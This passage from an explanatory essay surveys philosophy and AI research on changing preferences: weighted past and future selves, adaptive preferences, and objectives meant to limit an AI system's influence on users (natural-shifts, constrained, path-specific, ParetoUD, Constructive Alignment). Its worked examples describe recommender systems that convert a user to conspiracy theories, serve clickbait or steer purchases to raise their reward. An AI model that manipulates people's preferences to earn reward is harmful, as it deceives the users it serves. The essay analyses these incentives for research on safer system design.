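where each u is one self's rating and the weights add up to 1. If outcomes are uncertain, the person maximises the expected value of this sum, using the probabilities they now believe.

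Aneri, for example, has to choose between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. She slightly prefers conformity to self-direction. Conservation work would suit her as she is, but police work would probably make her value conformity much more. She rates a career in conservation at 5 in the past, the present and any future in which she chooses it. Her past and present selves rate a police career at 3, and the self she would become in the police rates it at 10. The police career is therefore worth

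3 × w_past + 3 × w_present + 10 × w_future = 3 + 7 × w_future

and conservation is worth 5. Aneri should join the police if her future self has a weight above 2/7.

| Past weight | Present weight | Future weight | Police | Conservation | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 | Conservation |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 5 | Conservation |
| 0 | 5/7 | 2/7 | 5 | 5 | Either |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5.3 | 5 | Police |
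| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 7.2 | 5 | Police |

The past self's preferences can also change the decision. If Aneri had once wanted to join the police and rated that career at 8, the weights in the second row would give it a score of 0.2 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.4, and she should join.

### What fixes the weights

Pettigrew argues that rationality places few constraints on the weights people give their different selves. He suggests that people may set these weights using considerations based on Parfit's idea that people have reason to care more about selves they are more closely connected to. A past self may earn weight by making sacrifices that benefit the present self. Selves may also be connected by shared memories, beliefs and experiences, which tend to fade with time, or by similar values. When comparing values, Pettigrew counts only those that concern outcomes the person thinks possible.

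Pettigrew appeals to similarity of values to answer a serious objection. Suppose someone in an oppressive society can either campaign to improve it or learn to approve of it. Their past, present and future selves would all rate campaigning at 6. The past and present selves rate learning to approve at 2, but the future self who had learned to approve would rate it at 18. If all three selves get equal weight, learning to approve averages (2 + 2 + 18)/3, or about 7.3, which is higher than the 6 for campaigning. Pettigrew calls such a conclusion monstrous. Even when a society is merely unfamiliar, dropping one's values so readily suggests a lack of commitment to them.

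Pettigrew replies that the approving self may have a low weight because its values are far from the present self's. With these numbers, campaigning is the better choice if that weight is below 1/4. As a later self's ratings become more extreme, its values move further away and its weight falls again. Pettigrew expects this to offset the higher ratings, but it does so only if the weight falls fast enough. If the approving self rated acquiescence at 82, the weight would have to be below 1/20. A designer who adopted this reply would need a measure of distance that lowers the weight enough to offset even very large ratings.

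Pettigrew also admits that the weighted sum can give different answers depending on how finely one describes the outcomes. He proposes describing them in enough detail that no past, present or future self would care about any further detail.

### Putting the selves on one scale

The number 10 in Aneri's case means nothing unless it can be compared with 3 and 5. Each self's scale comes from its attitude to risk. Suppose a self's worst outcome is worth 0 and its best is worth 100. If the self is indifferent between some outcome and a gamble with a 30% chance of the best and a 70% chance of the worst, that outcome is worth 30. But the choice of 0 and 100 is arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, and another self's scale could have a different zero point and unit size.

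One proposal is to assume that every self's worst outcome is equally bad and every self's best equally good. Pettigrew objects that people could then raise their rating of a lemon ice cream by imagining new tortures, since everything above the worst outcome would move up the scale. The economist John Harsanyi suggested imagining oneself in each position and comparing them directly. Paul's argument casts doubt on this method in the cases where it is most needed, because someone without children may be unable to imagine being a parent.

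One could also look for outcomes that both selves value equally. But if Aneri comes to value conformity more, this affects her rating of every fully described life, because each involves some degree of conformity. Even her rating of a life with chocolate ice cream depends on the job that comes with it.

Pettigrew's own solution is to compare differences in value. Suppose Aneri's earlier self rated police work at 3 and rated two outcomes 7 points apart. If her later self can judge that police work has risen in value by as much as that gap, its rating is now 10. Two independent judgements of this kind fix the later self's whole scale.

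Comparing ratings from different selves requires a common starting point as well as a common unit. If every rating by Aneri's police self were 3 points higher, police work would be worth 13 to her, and the future weight needed to choose it would fall from 2/7 to 1/5. The value of choosing conservation would stay the same, because that choice leads to a different future self. The method also relies on someone who remembers the old values and holds the new ones. No such person exists before Aneri chooses, so she has to predict that person's judgement or rely on people who made similar choices.

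### Binding a later self

Some preferences reverse because of impatience, without any change in ideals. Suppose a person can have a reward of 10 in May or a reward of 15 in June, and divides the value of each by one plus the number of months until it arrives. In March, the May reward is worth 10/3, or about 3.3, and the June reward is worth 15/4, or about 3.8, so they plan to wait. When May comes, the rewards are worth 10 and 7.5, so they take the smaller one. Someone who discounts at a constant 20% a month never reverses in this way, because the June reward is always worth 1.2 times as much to them as the May reward.

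In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz analysed how people plan when their preferences will change. People who don't foresee the change keep making plans and abandoning them. Those who do foresee it can bind themselves in advance, for example by locking money away until June. Strotz proposed that people who can't bind themselves choose the best plan among those their later selves will carry out.

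If asked why the March self should have authority over the May self, a supporter of binding can answer that the rewards are the same and only their distance in time has changed. That answer doesn't work when the person's values change. In one of Parfit's cases, a young Russian socialist arranges to give the estates he will inherit to the peasants. Only his wife can cancel the arrangement, and he makes her promise not to, even if he later asks. Years later, he has lost his ideals and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should refuse, because the older man is in an important sense not the person to whom she made the promise, and so can't release her from it. The older man could also complain that the young socialist gave away land that was, in the same sense, another person's.

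Alice's first request, that her assistant refuse to order unhealthy food, could be either kind of binding. Her case resembles the choice between May and June if she later asks for a burger out of impatience, and the nobleman's case if she asks because she no longer cares about her health.

### Preferences that adapt to what is available

The campaigner who learns to approve of oppression has what the political theorist Jon Elster calls an adaptive preference. His book *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A preference is adaptive if it shrinks to fit what a person can get, without the person being aware of the process. Elster contrasts this with deliberately learning to enjoy a life within one's means. He uses the idea to criticize utilitarianism, arguing that satisfying people's wants is poor evidence that a society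 treats them well if they want little because they have little.

Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) replies that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. Most people form their aims from the options available to them. A dancer who loses the use of a leg and comes to love the piano has adapted but not obviously made a mistake. Bruckner distinguishes good cases from bad ones by the person's own appraisal of the preference.

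However, the appraisal may itself be a product of adaptation. Someone who has learned to approve of their oppression may also approve of having learned to do so. A defender of Bruckner can reply that every appraisal has some history, and that dismissing all those shaped by circumstances would leave almost none. But that makes it more important to know who shaped the circumstances, a question the dancer and the fox did not have to ask.

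### When someone else chooses

Parfit, Bykvist, Paul, Pettigrew and Strotz wrote mainly about people choosing for themselves. Brandt and Elster also considered what a benefactor or a society should do for others, and both doubted that satisfying desires was the right aim.

Pettigrew can leave the weights largely to Aneri because the decision is hers. An assistant that chose them for her would need another justification, and its own connection to her selves would not provide one. Respect for her autonomy might, however, give it a reason to favour her present wishes. Parfit holds that what is best for a person does not depend more on their present desires than on their future ones, but that overriding their present desires may still be wrong because it infringes their autonomy. An assistant could therefore be wrong to push Aneri into the police even if it correctly predicted her future satisfaction.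 Pettigrew observes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) that theorists have hardly considered what changing preferences mean for autonomy.

Carroll and colleagues note that combining one person's preferences over time resembles combining different people's preferences, with the complication that an AI system's actions can change the preferences in question. Bob shows how much this matters. Apply the weighted sum to his three-step case, letting the self at each step rate the whole run. If the system always shows him conspiracy theories, the first self rates the run at −300 and the other two rate it at 300. With weight w on the first self, the total is

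−300w + 300(1 − w) = 300 − 600w

Leaving Bob alone is worth 30, because all three selves are then natural Bob. The system therefore converts him if w is below 0.45, as it is under equal weights. In effect, the conversion replaces two of the selves whose preferences the system counts with selves who favor converting him.

Asking people afterwards does not remove this advantage. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that governments may nudge people, which means steering their choices without restricting them, if the nudge makes people better off by their own judgment. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses Paul and Sunstein's concern that people may approve of a nudge only because it led to an experience that changed their values.

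Later approval of a choice is a poor guide to making it, even for someone choosing alone. Pettigrew imagines a reader who knows that they will get caught up in whichever of two novels they pick, and will then be glad to have read it. That gladness can't give them a reason to pick one book over the other, but the preference they have before starting can. If a recommender system picks the book, its designers could present the reader's gladness as evidence of a good choice, even though the reader would also have been glad to have read the other book.

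The nobleman's wife had to choose between her husband's earlier and later wishes, but nothing in Parfit's story suggests that she caused him to change. If she had spent years talking him out of socialism to keep the estates, his later request would be a much weaker reason to break her promise. Alice's assistant is in a similar position if Alice cancels her first request because the assistant has been soothing her worries about her health.

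## Objectives that limit influence on preferences

If an agent has helped to shape a person's later preferences, those preferences are poor evidence that it served the person well. A designer can limit the shaping itself or what the agent gains from it. Four objectives attempt this by comparing the agent's behaviour with a default, usually doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues define three of them for the DR-MDP. The fourth, the path-specific objective, comes from work on causal influence diagrams.

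### Rating events by natural evolution

The natural-shifts objective rates each step by the preferences the person would have had at that moment under the inaction policy. If several preference states were possible, it averages their ratings by probability. The agent maximises the expected value of

Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) R_θ(S_t, A_t, S_{t+1})

The agent's actions affect S_t and A_t but not the probabilities, so it can't raise its total by changing whose ratings count. The 2022 penalty on preference shifts in recommender systems used a similar idea.

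Unlike the initial-reward objective, this one can release a person from lock-in. Suppose Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the system starts. If the system did nothing, he would be natural Bob from step 2 onward, so the objective uses influenced Bob's ratings only for step 1. Over three steps, the best policy shows him the theories once and then stops, for a total of 100 + 10 + 10 = 120. Under the initial-reward objective, the best policy would show them all three times.

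This result holds only if the agent works out Bob's natural evolution once, at the start. If it replans at every step from his current preferences, the first showing leaves him influenced at step 2. The new forecast again starts from an influenced Bob, so the agent shows him the theories again. Carroll and colleagues also find that a replanning agent keeps influencing him. A designer could make the agent keep its original forecast, but that forecast would become outdated if Bob changed for reasons unrelated to the system.

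The objective does no better than initial reward for Derek, who would have remained ambitious under inaction. The agent therefore encourages him to be a poet throughout. The objective also works badly for the clickbait reader. If ordinary news counts as inaction, the reader would have stayed trusting, so the objective scores ten pieces of clickbait at 30 and ten pieces of news at 20. The actual reader loses trust after the first piece and would rate the ten pieces of clickbait at 3 in total.

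### Forbidding any departure

The constrained objective uses the ratings people give at the time, but allows only policies that leave the evolution of their preferences unchanged:

maximise E_π [Σ_t R_{θ_t}(S_t, A_t, S_{t+1})], subject to P(θ_1, …, θ_H | π) = P(θ_1, …, θ_H | π_noop)

This rules out influence by definition, so the agent can't convert Bob to get higher ratings from him later. The constraint should also cover the person's preferences after the last step. Otherwise the agent could show the reader clickbait at the end of the run without violating the constraint.

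In all five of Carroll and colleagues' worked examples (Bob, Diana, Derek, the reader and Charlie), the best permitted policy is to do nothing. The examples exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the agent has few actions, most of which change preferences. If Bob's system could also organise his calendar without affecting his views, and he valued that above inaction, then organising it would be a better permitted policy than doing nothing. A translation program or a route planner might work well under such a rule. A general assistant would work less well, since few long conversations leave every later preference exactly as it would have been. A designer could permit small departures, as Kanwal and Tran do with an influence budget, but would then have to decide how to measure them.

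The constraint also protects harmful changes, such as a slide into extremism that would have happened without the system.

Like the definition of influence, the rule misses changes that leave the probabilities the same. Suppose Alice again has an even chance of becoming a vegetarian, and the only restaurant opening near her is equally likely to be vegetarian or a steakhouse. Without the agent's influence, her tastes would match the restaurant half the time. An agent that persuaded her to like whichever restaurant opened would satisfy the rule and get higher ratings.

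### Leaving preferences out of the agent's plans

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, by Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, proposes an objective that gives an agent no credit for anything it gains by affecting people's preferences, though the agent may still affect them.

The designer first marks part of the world's state as delicate, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and that deliberate action on it can easily cause harm. Political beliefs are an example, since there may be no defensible ranking of them and designers might not be trusted to write one. The paper also includes asset prices, because rewarding a program for moving them might be illegal, and the system that computes the agent's reward, because the agent could disable any penalty for changing it. Everything else is robust state, which the agent may use freely.

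If preferences are the delicate state, the method works as follows:

1. The designer chooses a default action or policy.
2. The designer forecasts the preferences θ̄_1, θ̄_2, … that the person would have under that default.
3. For each action a that the agent could take, a simulation lets the rest of the world respond to a but gives the person the forecast preferences throughout.
4. Training favours the action with the highest simulated total, E[U(a, θ̄)].

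In the causal diagram, this removes every arrow from actions and world states into later preferences. No path then runs from the decision through preferences to the reward, so by the path test the agent has no control incentive over preferences.

Carroll and colleagues group the path-specific objective with the natural-shifts objective, but only the latter gives the agent a reason to frighten Charlie. The natural-shifts objective rates events by his original target of two units of water, but still predicts that he will drink more if he is anxious. The path-specific objective uses the forecast preferences both to rate events and to predict his behaviour. In the simulation, his target stays at two and he drinks one unit whatever the agent says, so the agent gains nothing by frightening him.

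Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways to make the forecast. The most principled is to simulate a trusted policy. If that is impossible, the designer can write a rule for how preferences usually drift, or hold them at their current value. Except for effects over a single step, no experiment can measure the quantity that the agent should maximise, because the experiment would need a person whose preferences came from one history while the rest of their world came from another. A simulator can combine the two histories, but only with further assumptions about how people work.

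### The barging example

In the paper's small test case, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path beside a river. The agent can take the long path, take the short path, or knock the person into the water. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | Reward 1, run ends | Reward 1, run ends |
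| Short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, run ends |
| Barge | Reward 0, person falls in | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, earning a reward of 10. The path-specific agent evaluates every plan as though the person will remain on the path. On that assumption, barging would not open the short way, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1. To compare the two by a better standard, the researchers subtract 11 for barging, a penalty that neither agent had in training. The ordinary agent's total falls to −1, while the path-specific agent's stays at 1.

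The researchers also gave the path-specific agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident. After such an accident, it took the short way, because its next forecast began with the person already in the river. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 with the penalty. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt count this flexibility as an advantage, and it probably is one for an ice-cream route, but it is less desirable with Bob. If the agent converts him by accident and then holds his preferences at their current value in its forecasts, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories.

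### The recommender simulation

A larger test used the simulated news recommender of Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user, ten types of article and 20 copies of the environment. Neural networks recommend articles and receive a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and users become more interested in the topics they see. Training lasts 2,000 steps. Every ten steps, a round of population-based training can favour networks that have made their users more predictable.

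The researchers marked users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, because they thought a service may fairly win loyalty by being good. They then changed the score that decides which networks to copy to use forecast preferences instead of actual ones. One forecast kept users' original preferences, another simulated random recommendations, and another assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic slowly grew stronger.

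Over 100 runs, all three forecasts slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it. Simulating random recommendations worked marginally better than the other two. Accuracy fell only slightly, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, because users came to like what they saw. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics repeatedly, so it changes their preferences faster than a random one, whether or not it gains by doing so.

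### Side effects and stability

The method removes arrows from the model the agent uses to evaluate its actions, but the effects those arrows represent remain in the world, so the agent may still change people as a by-product of earning reward.

Removing an agent's incentive to influence a reader's trust can also remove its reason to preserve that trust. An ordinary agent that looks ahead has a reason to preserve the clickbait reader's trust, because trust leads to good ratings later. If the designer marks trust as delicate and the agent's forecast holds it fixed, clickbait scores 3 at the first step and news scores 2, so the agent shows clickbait and the reader permanently loses trust. Marking trust as robust would restore the incentive to preserve it, but also any incentive to win it dishonestly. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call the choice of what to mark as delicate a complicated ethical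 decision.

Their safety argument therefore depends on the delicate state being stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to change it for the worse. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and are influenced from many directions. These beliefs would be unstable, for instance, if the articles that a user found most interesting also happened to radicalise them. One such harmful side effect is enough to show instability, but nobody has a general method for proving stability.

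Another problem arises when the agent has to learn the forecast from data. Carey and colleagues proposed a fix in which a recommender predicts clicks from users' original opinions. *Counterfactual control incentives*, a post by Gorman and Stuart Armstrong, applies this fix to a mobile game that makes money by selling weapons. The game matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. After losing, the player blames the opponent's weapon and buys one like it.

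Suppose the expensive weapon is a flashy sword that works exactly like a cheaper one. If the system uses the player's original opinion of the two swords to predict purchases, it predicts that the player will buy the cheap one after either match, so it gains nothing by promoting the flashy one. Suppose instead that the expensive weapon is a mace, and that watching the opponent makes the player overrate maces but also teaches the player how to use one. The system has no data on players who learned the skill and kept their original opinion, so it can't determine whether the skill or the changed opinion leads to the purchase. If it attributes the purchase to the skill, it will predict that the player would buy the mace even with the original opinion, and it will keep arranging the same matches.

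Replying to the post, researchers behind the original proposal agreed that side effects remain possible and said they had added the word "instrumental" to "control incentive" to mark the difference. Armstrong answered that the danger goes beyond side effects, since the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. The mace example supports him. The repair removes the incentive from the diagram but may leave the trained system's behavior unchanged.

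### Policies that every preference state accepts

The remaining objective permits influence under a strict condition. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if every reachable preference state rates it at least as highly as inaction:

E_π [Σ_t R_θ(S_t, A_t, S_{t+1})] ≥ E_{π_noop} [Σ_t R_θ(S_t, A_t, S_{t+1})] for every reachable θ

The ParetoUD objective chooses one of these policies that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other acceptable policy does at least as well by every preference state's ratings and better by at least one. The condition for acceptability resembles a rule in game theory that nobody should be worse off for joining a deal. It also generalises Pettigrew's proposed test for nudges, which a nudge passes if people would judge it beneficial both before and after it.

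ParetoUD compares each preference state's ratings of a policy only with that same state's ratings of inaction, so it needs no common scale across states. Carroll and colleagues illustrate it with Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system can persuade Taylor to choose either career, or it can do nothing. The table shows the gain over inaction for one step in Taylor's case, using invented numbers.

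| Policy | Gain by each preference state's ratings | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| Show Bob conspiracy theories | Natural −110, influenced +200 | No |
| Persuade Taylor to cook | Stuck +5, cook +8, teacher +3 | Yes |
| Persuade Taylor to teach | Stuck +5, cook +3, teacher +8 | Yes |

In Bob's case, inaction is the only option left. Taylor's case is normatively ambiguous because the best career depends on which of Taylor's preference states is used to judge it, but staying stuck is the worst outcome under all of them. ParetoUD therefore rules out inaction and allows either career, but it doesn't determine which to choose.

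If Taylor's possible future selves disagreed more strongly, the agent would again do nothing. Suppose that, compared with staying stuck, Taylor as a cook rated teaching at −10 and Taylor as a teacher rated cooking at −10. Neither career would meet the condition, although the present Taylor would welcome both. If those two ratings were only −1, each career would still fail alone, but tossing a coin between them would pass because the condition uses expected totals. The expected gains would be 5 for the present Taylor and 3.5 each for Taylor as a cook and as a teacher.

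Under ParetoUD, a single reachable preference state can block a policy that all the others favour, even if that state would arise only through manipulation. Suppose Bob's system could teach him to recognise false news. Natural Bob might welcome the lessons, while influenced Bob might resent them. As long as the system can turn natural Bob into influenced Bob, influenced Bob's ratings count and rule out the lessons. If the designer removed the system's access to conspiracy content and nothing else could convert Bob, his influenced state would be unreachable and ParetoUD could allow the lessons. ParetoUD is therefore less restrictive for an agent that has fewer ways to change people.

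Charlie's is the only one of Carroll and colleagues' five worked examples in which ParetoUD does anything. It makes him anxious enough to aim for three units of water, so that he drinks two. Whether his target is two, three or four units, he rates drinking two above drinking one, so the change is an improvement by the standards of every preference state. But his rating of his days falls from −1 to −5. The anxious state's ratings include the dissatisfaction that anxiety causes under every policy, including inaction, so it cancels out when policies are compared. ParetoUD therefore guarantees that the system is not harmful by the standards of any preference state, but it can still move a person into a state where they are more dissatisfied.

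Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real situations. This seems right for assistants that can influence people in many ways. They also say inaction is always acceptable under ParetoUD, which is too strong. Inaction always passes the comparison with itself, but it fails the efficiency test whenever every state favours something else, as Taylor's do. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes in some setting, designers should reconsider whether to build the system.

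### What a system does when it does nothing

All these methods need a default that counts as inaction, and changing the default can reverse which policy comes out best. The clickbait example has so far used ordinary news as the default, but on a site that already runs on clickbait, the default could just as easily be clickbait. Over ten steps, with the natural evolution computed once at the start, the best policies are as follows.

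| Objective | News is the default | Clickbait is the default |
|---|---|---|
| Natural-shifts | Always clickbait | Clickbait once, then news |
| Constrained | Always news | Clickbait once, then news |
| ParetoUD | Always news | Always clickbait |

If clickbait is the default, the reader would lose trust after the first step. The constrained objective then requires the system to destroy that trust, since preserving it would count as influence. ParetoUD requires clickbait at every step because the trusting reader rates ten pieces of clickbait at 30 in total, and replacing any of them with news would lower that total. A cautious designer might require a policy to pass against both defaults, but no policy does so under ParetoUD.

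For a tutor, doing nothing could mean staying silent, setting exercises in textbook order, or leaving the student with the usual teacher. A mediocre tutor might pass ParetoUD if the baseline is silence but fail if it is the usual teacher. The constrained objective has a more basic problem, because if a preference state includes beliefs, every successful lesson changes it. A tutor that obeyed the rule could teach only what the student would have learned anyway. Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build educational assistants and therapy chatbots.

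A therapy chatbot affects a person in distress even when it doesn't reply to their message. Its default might be to refer them to a human therapist, put them on a waiting list or give a neutral reply. Suppose the default is the waiting list, and the client would become steadily more hopeless on it. The constrained objective would then prevent the chatbot from helping them recover, and the natural-shifts objective would rate its sessions by the judgement of an increasingly hopeless person. ParetoUD would reject treatment if the client, once hopeless, rated every treatment as worse than none.

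A feed has to show some posts before others. Date order favours whoever posts most often, and random order still changed users' preferences in the simulation by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt. A commenter on Gorman's post pointed out that if every available post changes the reader's opinion, no method of choosing among them can leave that opinion unchanged. Kanwal and Tran similarly argue that no design for interaction is neutral. A company can still compare its feed with date order or random order, but those orderings also influence users.

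## Telling legitimate from illegitimate preference change

If every way of arranging a feed influences its users, a designer has to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable. A preference change is legitimate if it came about in a way that gives the new preferences authority. Legitimacy therefore depends on the history of the change as well as its result, and a DR-MDP contains little of that history.

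### The argument from identical structure

Carroll and colleagues argue that even if there is a right way to treat someone whose preferences change, a designer may be unable to find it in the mathematics of a DR-MDP. Their argument compares Bob with Diana, the tired woman whose AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, and has three premises:

1. Apart from the names, the two problems have the same states, actions, transitions and ratings.
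2. A general rule for choosing policies uses only this structure, so it gives matching answers to problems that differ only in their names.
3. The right answers do not match, because the system should leave Bob alone but should nudge Diana.

If all three are true, no general rule gives the right answer in both cases.

The third premise is the easiest to doubt, and Carroll and colleagues adopt it only for the sake of argument. They consider leaving Diana alone roughly acceptable and nudging her hard to assess. Anyone who would leave both people alone has no reason to object to a rule that does so. But the same numbers also fit other cases. For example, Diana might be severely depressed, refuse treatment while ill, and be grateful for it once she recovers. Fewer people would accept a rule that always leaves her untreated.

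Another objection is that the model omits relevant facts, such as the falsity of the conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could list all such facts. They also reply that two people's true ratings might still match, especially if ratings from different people or different times have no common scale. A modeller can then stretch or shift each set of ratings without changing its meaning. For example, natural Bob's 10 and −100 can become 1 and 0, and influenced Bob's −100 and 100 can become 0 and 1. With one world state and two actions, the only information in each set is which action the person prefers. Bob's case then has the same structure as every other case in which an action moves someone from one of two opposed states to the other and inaction moves them back.

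A designer could still distinguish Bob's model from Diana's by recording whether each action exposes the person to falsehoods. But the designer would also have to instruct the system to count falsehoods against a policy, and that instruction needs a justification from outside the model.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

One such instruction could be a ban on manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe four concepts that definitions of manipulation by AI systems can draw on: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

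Incentives help to predict manipulation, but a system can manipulate people without an incentive to do so, since language models can learn manipulative habits by imitating internet text. Incentives also don't distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. A trainer app that maximises the ratings Diana gives at the time has an incentive to energise her, just as the feed has an incentive to convert Bob.

They define a system as intending a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This excludes influence that happens by chance. Kenton and colleagues test whether a system adapts to how people respond to influence, and this test could help detect intent. But a good teacher would also adapt, so the test can't show whether the purpose of the influence is acceptable.

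Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. People can't consent to an influence they don't know about, and they may fail to resist it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) calls covertness a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. A feed could tell Bob that it aims to win him over and then lie to him, while a trainer app could quietly pick the moments when Diana is most open to suggestion.

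Covertness is also hard to measure. Users may misunderstand how a system works, and asking them whether the system changed them can prompt them to say yes. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards a hidden objective, and uses changes in people's beliefs to test whether an interface that discloses manipulation can reduce its effects. Belief change is a workable measure in this experiment because the researchers gave the system its hidden objective. Elsewhere, belief change alone isn't enough to identify manipulation, since an honest argument may change beliefs just as much.

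Harm seems closer to what people object to. Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss a definition under which an action harms a person if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. Showing Bob conspiracy theories harms him judged by natural Bob's ratings but benefits him judged by influenced Bob's, so someone must decide whose ratings count before applying the definition to him. Some apparent manipulation may also do good. For example, changing the default on organ donor forms can greatly increase registrations, partly because people tend to keep the default.

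### Preferences about preferences

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between wanting something and wanting to want it. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he described an unwilling addict, who craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving, and a willing addict, who is glad to have the craving.

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines meta-preferences as preferences about one's own preferences, such as wishing not to have one's racist instincts. It adds "preference-change preferences", which concern how preferences form. For example, someone might be willing to become religious through study but not through subliminal messages.

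These preferences can distinguish Diana from Bob if the model has room for them. Let the rating of a step depend on the person's preferences before and after it:

R_θ(S_t, θ_t, A_t, S_{t+1}, θ_{t+1})

Suppose tired Diana would like to be someone who enjoys exercise, so she adds 150 to any step that leaves her energised (the numbers are invented). A nudge is now worth −100 + 150 = 50 to her, compared with 10 for being left alone. Natural Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, so he subtracts 150, and conversion is worth −250. Each comparison uses the ratings of one preference state, so it needs no common scale. If Diana added only 100, the nudge would be worth 0 and she would still rather be left alone. This fits Franklin and colleagues' view that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

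People can have mixed feelings about a preference without wanting to change it. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) gives the example of a guilty pleasure, which a person may not want to lose. The paper also describes meta-preferences as more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what people want for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness may change both.

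That stability gives some protection against shallow manipulation, but a thorough manipulator can change both levels. Influenced Bob might be glad that he believes conspiracy theories, want the feed to keep him that way and approve of how it persuaded him. He would resemble Frankfurt's willing addict. A designer could use only his meta-preferences from before the influence, which would protect natural Bob. But someone who grew up in a cult may want never to doubt it, and the same rule would prevent an assistant from helping them think for themselves.

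Many philosophers appeal instead to what a person would want on reflection, with full information, no pressure and enough time. Franklin and colleagues object that these conditions are meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments rather than calm ones. The two versions of Bob might also disagree about what it means to be well informed, since influenced Bob may think it includes reading the websites that converted him.

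### Taking part in one's own change

Nora Ammann's workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. In her account, legitimacy depends on how the change happens, specifically how far people direct it themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it.

Ammann illustrates the distinction with three people who come to love jazz. One man suspects that he is missing something and goes to concerts until he appreciates the music. A woman joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Someone else becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system keeps offering them jazz videos. Ammann considers the man's change legitimate and the woman's illegitimate, while the recommender case has features of both. All three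 end up loving jazz, so the preference they end up with can't explain why the cases differ in legitimacy.

This approach avoids comparing the ratings of different selves, and it covers lock-in, which a ban on manipulation might miss. How it applies to someone who has been successfully manipulated is less clear. Influenced Bob can close the app whenever he likes, but he no longer wants to. If being able to close it were enough, his conversion would count as legitimate. The ability to stop must therefore include the ability to recognise reasons for stopping, and someone has to judge whether Bob can still recognise them.

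A preference change can also be legitimate when the person is unable to stop it. An addict may choose a locked clinic because they expect to want to leave. Children have little control over their upbringing, yet few people would call all the values they learn illegitimate. Ammann presents her account as a starting point and wants to test it on parenting and education.

### The five constraints of Constructive Alignment

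Kanwal and Tran combine several of these ideas in *Constructive Alignment*. Their system tries to maximise an estimate of a person's well-being over a whole run, but may use only policies that satisfy five constraints. The last column of the table covers the case where the system has converted Bob so thoroughly that he is content with the result.

| Constraint | Requirement | Would converted Bob pass? |
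|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict among his wants, goals, commitments and values stays below a limit | Yes, if the conversion caused little conflict |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end, he does not reject the run | Yes |
| Bounded influence | His preferences stay close to where a baseline policy would have taken them | No, if the limits are tight |
| Epistemic integrity | Errors in the factual beliefs that shape his preferences do not increase | No, if the system misled him about facts |
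| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is about his preferences, the more it protects his future options | Possibly |

The inner coherence constraint adds up the conflict at each step and limits the total. Suppose the limit is 5 and later steps count as much as earlier ones. An honest change of mind that causes a conflict of 2 at each of five steps adds up to 10 and fails. A sudden conversion that causes a conflict of 4 at one step and none afterwards passes. Because deliberation often involves being torn for a while, the constraint can favour manipulation over deliberation.

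For reflective endorsement, let ξ again be the record of a run and θ_{H+1} the person's preferences when it ends. The constraint is

D_refl(ξ; θ_{H+1}) ≤ ε_refl

where D_refl measures how dissatisfied the person is with the run in hindsight and ε_refl is the most dissatisfaction allowed. Influenced Bob wouldn't revise anything, so his dissatisfaction is zero. Had the conversion failed, natural Bob would have objected to the attempt. The constraint is thus easier to satisfy when manipulation succeeds, a weakness that it shares with the final-reward objective. Kanwal and Tran mention that one could instead require endorsement over a period of time. If the period included natural Bob, his objection would count. But so would the objection of a student who hates a hard course halfway through and is glad of it at the end.

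Bounded influence does not depend on the person's approval. It compares average preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π_0:

Δ_t = d(E_π[θ_t], E_{π_0}[θ_t])

Here d is a measure of distance. The constraint requires that

Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_{H+1} ≤ B, and Δ_t ≤ δ_max at every t

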